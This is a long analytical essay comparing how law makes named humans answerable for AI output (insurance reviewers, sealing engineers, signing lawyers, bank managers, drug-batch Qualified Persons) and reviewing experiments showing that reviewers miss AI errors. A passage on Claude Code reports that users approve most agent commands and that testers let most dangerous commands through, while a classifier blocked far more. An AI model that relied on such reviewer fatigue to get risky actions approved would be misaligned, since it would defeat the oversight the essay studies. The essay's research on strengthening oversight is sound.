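The reviewer normally has up to five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. A refusal must include a clear explanation, the criteria and the clinical reasons. The notice to the treating doctor must also give the responsible reviewer's name and direct telephone number. The reviewer therefore has a good reason to read the file, because the doctor can call and ask what the reviewer read.

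The insurer must also let regulators inspect the software and must periodically review how well it performs. California therefore requires both a named reviewer and institutional oversight. If an insurer breaks any of these rules, the state can fine it for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

Cigna's PxDx system is a useful test of this law's wording. Cigna said PxDx wasn't AI, but the law covers any software tool. A doctor also couldn't consider a patient's history in the average review time of 1.2 seconds. However, California reserved these refusals for licensed professionals before the new law, and the bill doesn't set a minimum time for a review. To prove that a doctor hadn't considered the history, a regulator would need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

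### The engineer's seal

American engineers have a stricter rule. The plans for most large buildings and public works need the seal of a state-licensed professional engineer, who may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", meaning direct control and personal supervision. *Responsible Charge*, a statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion", and to make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who do. Reviewing somebody else's finished drawings isn't enough if the engineer had no involvement in the design.

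Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for sealing plans that they neither prepared nor directed. A typical rule, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, bars architects and engineers from doing this. Rubber-stamping therefore has a broader legal meaning in engineering than elsewhere. Under the ICO's criteria, someone who studies a finished recommendation carefully can provide meaningful involvement, but an engineer who studies a stranger's finished plan just as carefully and then seals it still breaks the rule as NSPE understands it, even if the plan is perfect.

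The rule makes sense because a finished drawing leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. It shows the size of a beam, but it may not show the load the designer assumed or the safer layout the designer rejected to save money. Someone who was there when the designer made those choices could have questioned them.

Some states are more lenient about late review. Utah's sealing statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets a licensee seal work after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. Lawmakers wrote such rules with human designers in mind, and it isn't obvious how the rules apply when software produced the first draft.

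NSPE's ethics board considered that problem in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a hypothetical case about an environmental engineer who turns to AI after her mentor retires. She has it draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, then checks key facts against journal articles and rewords some passages. She also has it generate plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure, gives them a cursory review and adjusts a few elements. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations.

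The board decided that using AI to draft the plans wasn't unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of them before applying her seal. It accepted that she had kept the report under her direction and control, though it criticised her for uploading the client's confidential information and leaving out technical citations. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, but recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

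These conclusions are hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition. The engineer supplied information and instructions for both jobs, and the main difference was how carefully she checked the results. If checking finished work is never enough, the report should have failed too. The board compared AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets guidelines and constraints and then challenges the intern's recommendations. On that view, writing the instructions counts as involvement in the work. The report also required fewer engineering decisions than the plans, which may be why a thorough check seemed sufficient. But if a few prompts count as involvement, responsible charge over AI will depend mostly on the quality of the review, and the rule will lose much of what made it distinctive.

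### What engineering boards say about AI

State licensing boards have mostly concluded that they don't need a new rule for AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool. Engineers may use it if they review its outputs for completeness and accuracy, but they shouldn't use it for projects outside their competence.

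North Carolina's licensing board is more demanding in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). An engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must also keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and the AI's inputs and outputs, to show that they were in responsible charge.

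The engineer only has to be able to reproduce the design, so AI can still save her the time of producing it. But the requirement limits AI to designs she could have produced herself. Suppose software searches millions of possible trusses and finds one that carries the required load with a fifth less steel. An engineer might be able to confirm its strength with standard structural calculations, yet have no realistic chance of finding it herself. Read literally, the North Carolina guidelines would stop her from sealing it. As AI gets better at design, this rule will exclude more good designs, unless the board decides that being able to verify the result is enough.

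Regulators elsewhere have mainly restated that the engineer remains responsible. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, states that choosing to use an AI tool "does not transfer or reduce professional accountability". *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, relays a statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. NCEES expects AI outputs to be independently checked before anyone uses them, but Idaho hasn't made the statement part of its law. In October, NSPE was still collecting views on how AI changes an engineer's duties, according to the description of its seminar *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

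NCEES has also considered writing the principle into the definition of a seal. Its licensure committee proposed in *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) that a seal should represent that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Under that definition, a professional who sealed an AI design without examining it would be making a false statement as well as being careless.

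A board can fine an engineer or take away their licence, but it usually has to hear about the problem first. Raybon (2025), in *Regulation in the AI Era*, warned Florida's engineers that stamping drawings without meaningful oversight is "a legal and ethical risk". Her newsletter also reports that in the year to June 2025 the Florida board renewed 41,603 engineers' licences, processed 192 complaints about engineering practice and issued 17 final orders. It suspended two licences and revoked none.

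Those figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how common plan stamping is. They could mean that Florida's engineers are careful, or that clients seldom find out who did the work. The State of Oklahoma describes a case, decided after a hearing in January 2026, in which a firm had presented plans as the product of lawful responsible charge. An engineer who had worked there until 2023 said the plans weren't his and he hadn't authorised them. With that kind of deception, another engineer can testify, but there may be no such witness if an engineer seals an AI's design after a two-minute look.

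### What a lawyer signs

Lawyers can sign work they did not help draft, provided they have checked it. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied this principle to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The ABA is a voluntary body, but most states have adapted its model rules into binding ones. Vaquill, a legal software company, quotes the opinion as stating that relying on a tool's output without appropriate verification "could violate the duty to provide competent representation". The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that lawyers also need a "reasonable understanding" of AI, or help from someone who has it.

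The appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The ABA's opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. The ABA therefore accepts a tested process in place of a full review for some work, whereas the ICO says that when a reviewer only spot-checks decisions, the unchecked ones are still solely automated. The two rules have different purposes, since the lawyer is serving a client who can ask and pay for more checking.

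Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence. The lawyer must therefore know that each cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for. The lawyer is not excused if a junior colleague or a chatbot made the mistake.

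Letting lawyers review finished work is reasonable, even though engineers can't, because a brief sets out its reasoning and a reader can look up each authority. An engineering drawing may not show the assumption that matters. But checking a brief's citations won't reveal a precedent that the AI left out. Lawyers must tell the court about binding authority that directly contradicts their client's position if the other side hasn't mentioned it, so they need to know the law well enough to notice a gap or do some research of their own.

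Some courts have added rules about AI. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas has required lawyers to review and verify computer-generated content since December 2023. The neighbouring Northern District requires lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on its first page. The federal appeals court that covers both districts proposed making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but it dropped the proposal in 2024 and reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings. Individual judges also issue their own orders, so requirements may differ even within the same court.

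Disclosure helps a judge decide what to look at closely, but it doesn't make the brief more accurate. A requirement to verify addresses accuracy more directly. In both cases the signature is the main record, and the court usually finds out that the lawyer didn't check the brief only after somebody else checks it. The court can then sanction the lawyer, and under Rule 11 it must normally hold the law firm jointly responsible. The state's disciplinary authority can also act against the lawyer's licence.

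According to Foley & Lardner, the ABA speculated that lawyers might one day have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. A lawyer who relied only on her own research could then be acting carelessly. She would still have to sign the filing, but she might need an AI system to check her work first.

### The manager in charge of the process

Banks make too many decisions for a licensed professional to sign each one. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish executives because large committees had made many of the decisions and nobody seemed to be in charge of them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

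Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a regulator must approve each person who takes a senior management role, and a written statement sets out their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can take action against the manager responsible for that part of the business. The regulator has to show that the manager didn't take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. It can then fine the manager or ban them from the industry.

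A failed computer upgrade at TSB, a British bank, shows what this involves. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, which immediately began to fail. Many of its 5.2 million customers couldn't use their accounts normally, and some problems lasted until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. A few months later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the company supplying the platform. He was answerable for how the bank checked that the supplier was ready, not for examining individual accounts.

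The same approach could apply to the lending model that wrongly refused a nurse after her maternity leave. If the head of lending had ignored a series of complaints from new mothers, the regulator would have a strong case against her. If she had tested the model sensibly and nobody could have foreseen the problem, the regulator would probably have no case, and the nurse might have to seek a remedy from the bank.

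Managers can't yet be sure what counts as reasonable for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Without clear guidance, a manager may keep a reviewer on every decision because that would be easier to defend, even if the firm's own figures showed the reviewers were making decisions worse.

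American brokers work under a mix of the two approaches. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires each firm to have written supervisory procedures. It also requires firms to put each type of business under a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed the relevant exams. In 2024 FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

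FINRA generally requires a principal to approve an advertisement or other message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Firms can usually supervise messages to fewer people by checking a sample. A chatbot that writes a separate answer for each customer might therefore need less prior approval than a single newsletter, even though it could send far more text in a day. The distinction made sense when a broker had to write each letter, but it is a poor guide to risk when one faulty model can give thousands of people the same bad advice in separate messages.

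US trading rules rely on automatic limits that block dangerous orders before they reach the market, and the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the firm's controls comply. In 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. A working limit could have stopped the orders, which came too fast for a human reviewer to approve individually.

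### The person who releases a batch of medicine

Drug manufacturers in the EU must employ a Qualified Person, who has a relevant scientific degree and practical experience. A batch cannot go on sale until the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and tested it in line with the law and the medicine's authorisation. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties.

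The Qualified Person can't inspect every tablet, and some tests destroy the sample, so they rely on production records, laboratory results, supplier audits and the work of colleagues. Their signature covers a particular batch, but most of the evidence behind it concerns the process. This arrangement could also work for AI systems that produce more than anyone can read, provided the person who signs can demand better evidence and stop the release.

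EU regulators are deciding how AI may be used in drug manufacturing. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that the Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on Annex 22, a proposed addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). For critical uses, which can affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability, the draft allows only models that always give the same output for the same input and don't keep learning. Digital Journal explains that the draft permits generative AI only for non-critical tasks with a human in the loop.

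Other rules often treat a human reviewer as a reason to allow a risky system, but Annex 22 apparently does not treat a reviewer as enough to make a language model safe for critical work.

The draft lets human review make up for less testing of a permitted model. A manufacturer that tests a model less because an operator will make the decision must keep records of the review, and may need someone to check every output. It must also monitor the operator's training and performance, as it would for any other manual process, a requirement that goes further than data protection law or the AI Act. The draft also requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, which a manufacturer can show only if it has measured that process.

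The final text may be less strict about generative AI. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, according to its notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the exclusion of language models and held a workshop on the annex in the summer. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks the ban may not survive and argues that some of the draft's requirements fit language models badly. For instance, a manufacturer must prove that its test data were independent of the training data, which is difficult when it doesn't know what the model was trained on. In October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft.

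### Licensing the checker or holding the manager accountable

These fields differ partly because of how many decisions their practitioners make and how easily they can undo them. A structural engineer may seal a few dozen designs a year, few enough to check individually, and a collapsed building can't be restored. A bank may screen millions of card payments in a day, so it can't afford to have a person check each one, but it can usually reverse a mistaken block.

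A personal licence also gives the reviewer some independence. An engineer who refuses to seal a dangerous plan can tell her employer that she would lose her career if she sealed it, and the employer can't lawfully proceed without a seal. A benefits caseworker who misses a target can't give that reason. But the licence doesn't give the engineer more time. If she works 2,000 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each design, she can seal 50. If AI drafts the designs and her firm expects her to seal 500, she has four hours for each. The definition of responsible charge doesn't set a minimum review time, so she may not learn whether four hours was enough until something goes wrong and the board investigates.

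Unlike most licensed reviewers, an accountable manager can hire staff, order tests, change suppliers or switch the model off. But she may never hear about an unusual applicant whose case the model got wrong, and a court may still find that she acted reasonably.

Legislators can combine models. California requires a qualified person to make each refusal and fines the insurer if one doesn't, so the company has a reason to give its doctors enough time. An engineering firm that pushes its staff to seal too many AI designs may face less direct pressure if the board disciplines only the engineer. Some legislators are also considering rules that cover several professions. Woolston (2026), in *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*, reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to create a model policy on generative AI for the state's licensed professionals.

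| Field | Who reviews | What they examine, and when | What they can do | Main record | Who punishes failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice software (US) | Licensed clinician | Basis of the advice, before acting on it | Reject the advice | Patient's medical record | Medical boards and courts (clinician); FDA (maker) |
| Insurance refusals (California) | Licensed, competent professional | Treating provider's advice, patient's history and circumstances, before refusing | Approve, change or refuse | Written reasons, with reviewer's name and number | State regulator (insurer) |
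| Engineering plans (US) | Engineer in responsible charge | The design, from start to finish | Change or reject the work | Seal and project records | State board (engineer) |
| Court filings (US) | Lawyer who signs | Law, facts and citations, before filing | Change or withhold the filing | Signature | Court (lawyer and usually firm); state disciplinary authority (lawyer) |
| Financial services (UK) | Approved senior manager | The process, continuously | Change or stop the system | Statement of responsibilities | FCA or PRA (manager and firm) |
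| Medicine batches (EU) | Qualified Person | Production and test evidence, before release | Refuse release | Register of certified batches | National authorities (Qualified Person and manufacturer) |

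## How well reviewers catch AI errors

Most professional rules specify who must examine the AI's work, on the assumption that this person will recognise a mistake. Experiments suggest that even experts often miss mistakes. Reviewers may trust a machine too readily, struggle to set aside an answer they have already seen, check less carefully when nearly every output is right, or lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. These problems can occur together but don't all have the same remedy.

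### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving experts some wrong suggestions and counting how many they accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

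| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and 30% of them were wrong, an error rate that a hospital would be unlikely to accept. The figures show how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how many cancers they would miss at work.

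Wrong advice doesn't always do this much damage. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, 45 eye doctors judged 120 photographs for the presence and severity of glaucoma, first alone and then, at least a week later, with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. Alone, they were right 48.4% of the time. With the AI, they were right 63.9% of the time when its advice was correct and 47.9% when it was wrong. Wrong advice seems to have barely changed their accuracy, perhaps because they found the task so hard that they would have got many of those photographs wrong anyway. The comparison is rough because the 48.4% covers all the photographs and the 47.9% covers only those the AI misjudged.

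Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half got the model's unaltered suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

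Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave those with unaltered suggestions an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians with unaltered suggestions also put the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on each of those. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

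### The machine or the mistake

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a senior colleague will probably also make a worse diagnosis. On this view, the trial confirms that bad advice is harmful, but not that doctors are especially trusting of machines.

A human-advice control would help to show whether the errors do more harm when physicians believe they come from AI. The researchers could give a third group the same altered suggestions but attribute them to a colleague, and give a fourth group no advice. Suppose the physicians scored 80% without advice and 70% with the errors attributed to AI. If they also scored 70% with the errors attributed to a colleague, the AI label would have made no difference. If they scored 77%, the label would account for 7 of the 10 points lost. They might even score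 below 70% with the colleague's advice, especially if they thought the colleague was a professor.

Some evidence supports the objection. In experiments reported in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) found that people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers later became worse at detecting even its obvious errors. He also found that human expertise still influences people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise does.

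A hospital that relies on reviewers still has a problem when a doctor misses an error in an AI's note, even if the doctor would have missed the same error in a colleague's. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning staff not to trust AI will do little if other people's errors mislead them just as easily.

### Noticing that a system is unreliable

A reviewer who can't tell when an individual output is wrong might still notice over time that the outputs don't match what happens to people. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians.

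In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were in fact meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

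The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The second rating was almost exactly right, but they overrated the drug for the patients the AI had recommended it for. Their treatment choices helped to hide this error, because at those rates about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others. The labels would therefore look correct to anyone who counted recoveries without allowing for who had received the drug.

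That can't explain the second experiment, in which another 118 physicians tested a drug that did nothing, as patients in both groups recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the right answer was zero for both.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was sensible to give its labels some weight at first. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been reasonable deference. Deference explains the first few treatments better than it explains the ratings given after 60 patients. The researchers had also run the experiments on members of the public without describing the labels as AI-generated, and those participants made the same mistakes. This result fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and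 Shimizu, though a proper test would vary the description within one group of doctors.

A reviewer may also need to notice that a previously reliable system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The study calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

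The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, they must have accepted about 42% of its mistakes. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants who classified the recordings without it.

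Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Many seem to have doubted themselves instead. Half had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and their confidence in these first answers fell from block to block even though their accuracy didn't.

The experiment took place in a laboratory, where doctors had no patient to examine, and it always followed the same order. Few real systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would give doctors more time to notice it but would also be less obvious.

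### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is a tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, even without a reason to trust it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel's number was plainly irrelevant to the question, so anchoring can't be just excessive trust in machines.

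In a review, the anchor is usually the AI's output. The reviewer looks for evidence that supports it, finds some, and stops. This could happen even to a reviewer who thinks the AI is mediocre. It may help explain why, in the first of the drug experiments, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinions of this one's reliability made no significant difference to how they used its labels.

The AI can also anchor on the person's answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that was meant to analyse each case independently and then compare its views with the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the clinician went first and the AI could see the clinician's answers. A doctor who asks for a second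 opinion this way may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly reflects the doctor's own answers.

### When errors become rare

The experiments above contained far more errors than a good AI system would make. Someone who reviews a system with a 1% error rate must stay alert through about a hundred correct outputs for each wrong one.

People are bad at catching AI errors. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Factories and power stations had installed automatic controls because these did the job better than the operators, and then asked the operators to check that the controls were working.

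People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they aren't tired or bored. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people could still tell images with a target from those without, but had become less willing to say that one was there.

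These percentages come from searching images and may not apply to other kinds of review, such as reading a loan file. If they did apply, a better AI would still leave fewer mistakes after review. If an AI made 500 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who missed 7% of them would let 35 through. If a better AI made only 10, a reviewer who missed 30% would let 3 through. The people affected by the decisions would be better off even though the reviewer caught a smaller share of the errors, mostly because the AI made fewer of them.

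Robert Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors working with AI, but he has warned against relying on their vigilance. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), a commentary he wrote with Julia Adler-Milstein and Donald Redelmeier, suggests ways to design AI tools that make human vigilance more effective, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary.

### Losing the skill to judge

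Bainbridge's best-known irony, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, is that the more an automated system does, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared when it matters most. Bainbridge added that an operator usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

The most widely discussed evidence from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before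 and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for a society of gastroenterologists, points out several weaknesses in the study. It was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways the researchers could only partly adjust for. It didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The fall in the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant.

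Three months seems a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit is at least as plausible. Zhou cites an earlier study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, and they may have kept doing so when it was off. A habit would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but patients would be no safer until it was reversed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

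| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. The results make it unlikely that the experienced doctors declined as much as the Polish estimate suggests, though they could have declined a little. The two studies used different software and measures, and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about any of them.

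Even the inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Neither study can show what happens to someone who learns the job with AI from the first day. Mitchell and colleagues worry that such people may never develop the skills they would need to review the AI.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents add another difficulty, because they can ask one person for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before changing files or running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

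Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure proves that users weren't checking them.

Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. A classifier, a separate program that judges whether a command is safe to run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

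Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although people who work through long sessions may also have been less cautious to begin with. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, which fatigue can't explain. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that a well-known product wouldn't suggest anything harmful, and rest would fix neither problem.

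Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since an agent that doesn't stop for permission can do more work, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. But the gap between 14% and 89% is probably too large for bias alone to explain. The classifier still let through 116 of the dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic has since made it the default for individual and team customers, but it remains optional for large enterprises.

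Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about preference, not safety, since a user can reject a safe plan that would build the wrong feature. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. But reading the plan carefully won't reveal a harmful command that the plan doesn't mention.

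### Forming a view first

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI, though participants liked the most effective ones least.

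Later results are mixed. In the heart-sound study, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. With 24 people in each group, the size of that gap is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

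In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 American physicians scored 82% when they gave their own view first and 85% when the AI went first, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's view first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI was usually right, so the trial mostly tested whether physicians could benefit from good advice and is weaker evidence on whether they could resist bad advice.

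The heart-sound study suggests why reviewers may miss AI errors even when they form their own view first. As the AI got worse, the participants' first answers stayed about as accurate as before, but participants could then change them, and they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A hospital could instead lock the first answer and send every disagreement with the AI to another doctor.

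This would catch more of the AI's mistakes, but as the AI improves, the number of disagreements to resolve would fall much more slowly than the number of mistakes. Suppose the doctor is right on 80% of 1,000 recordings, the AI is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 260 recordings, and the AI will be wrong on 80 of those. If the AI is right on 99%, they will disagree on 206, and the AI will be wrong on only 8 of those.

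### Planted errors

Planting known errors among real cases, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, could improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) also recommends planted errors, along with thresholds at which the AI must defer.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases and ten contain a real error. Adding 50 cases with planted errors would increase the work by 5% and raise the share of cases with an error from 1% to nearly 6%. If the reviewer caught 30 of the 50, the organisation could estimate a catch rate of 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

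Wolfe's group found some evidence that planting errors also keeps people alert. Several attempts to overcome the low-prevalence effect failed, but people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. These experiments used image searches, and none of the experiments on AI advice described above tested planted errors. Reviewers who expect more errors may also overrule more correct outputs, so the organisation should count how often this happens.

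The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to spot an invented court case or an impossible date but still miss a plausible summary that omits something important. Someone must also remove every planted error before it affects a patient or an applicant.

### Second readers and fewer cases

A second reader helps most when their mistakes are independent of the first reader's. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists misjudged 54.5% of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. If two of them made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 30% of those images. But both would have seen the same wrong suggestion, so the true figure would probably be higher. It would be better if the second reader saw neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's, so that neither could influence them, but this means paying somebody to do the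 whole job again.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases is the simplest remedy, but it may not be enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists time to assess the output as one of four conditions for meaningful oversight, and more time would help a doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each insurance claim. But two groups under much less time pressure still accepted many wrong answers. The participants in the heart-sound study had only 40 recordings, a quiet room, a break halfway through and as many replays as they liked, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case.

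A smaller caseload also leaves errors just as rare. Someone who reviews 20 outputs a day instead of 200 still finds an error in only one of every hundred. An organisation can raise that share by sending reviewers only the cases in which the AI's stated confidence is low. Reviewers would then have more time and more reason to look, but they would never see the mistakes the AI made with high stated confidence.

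## When a reviewer improves on the AI alone

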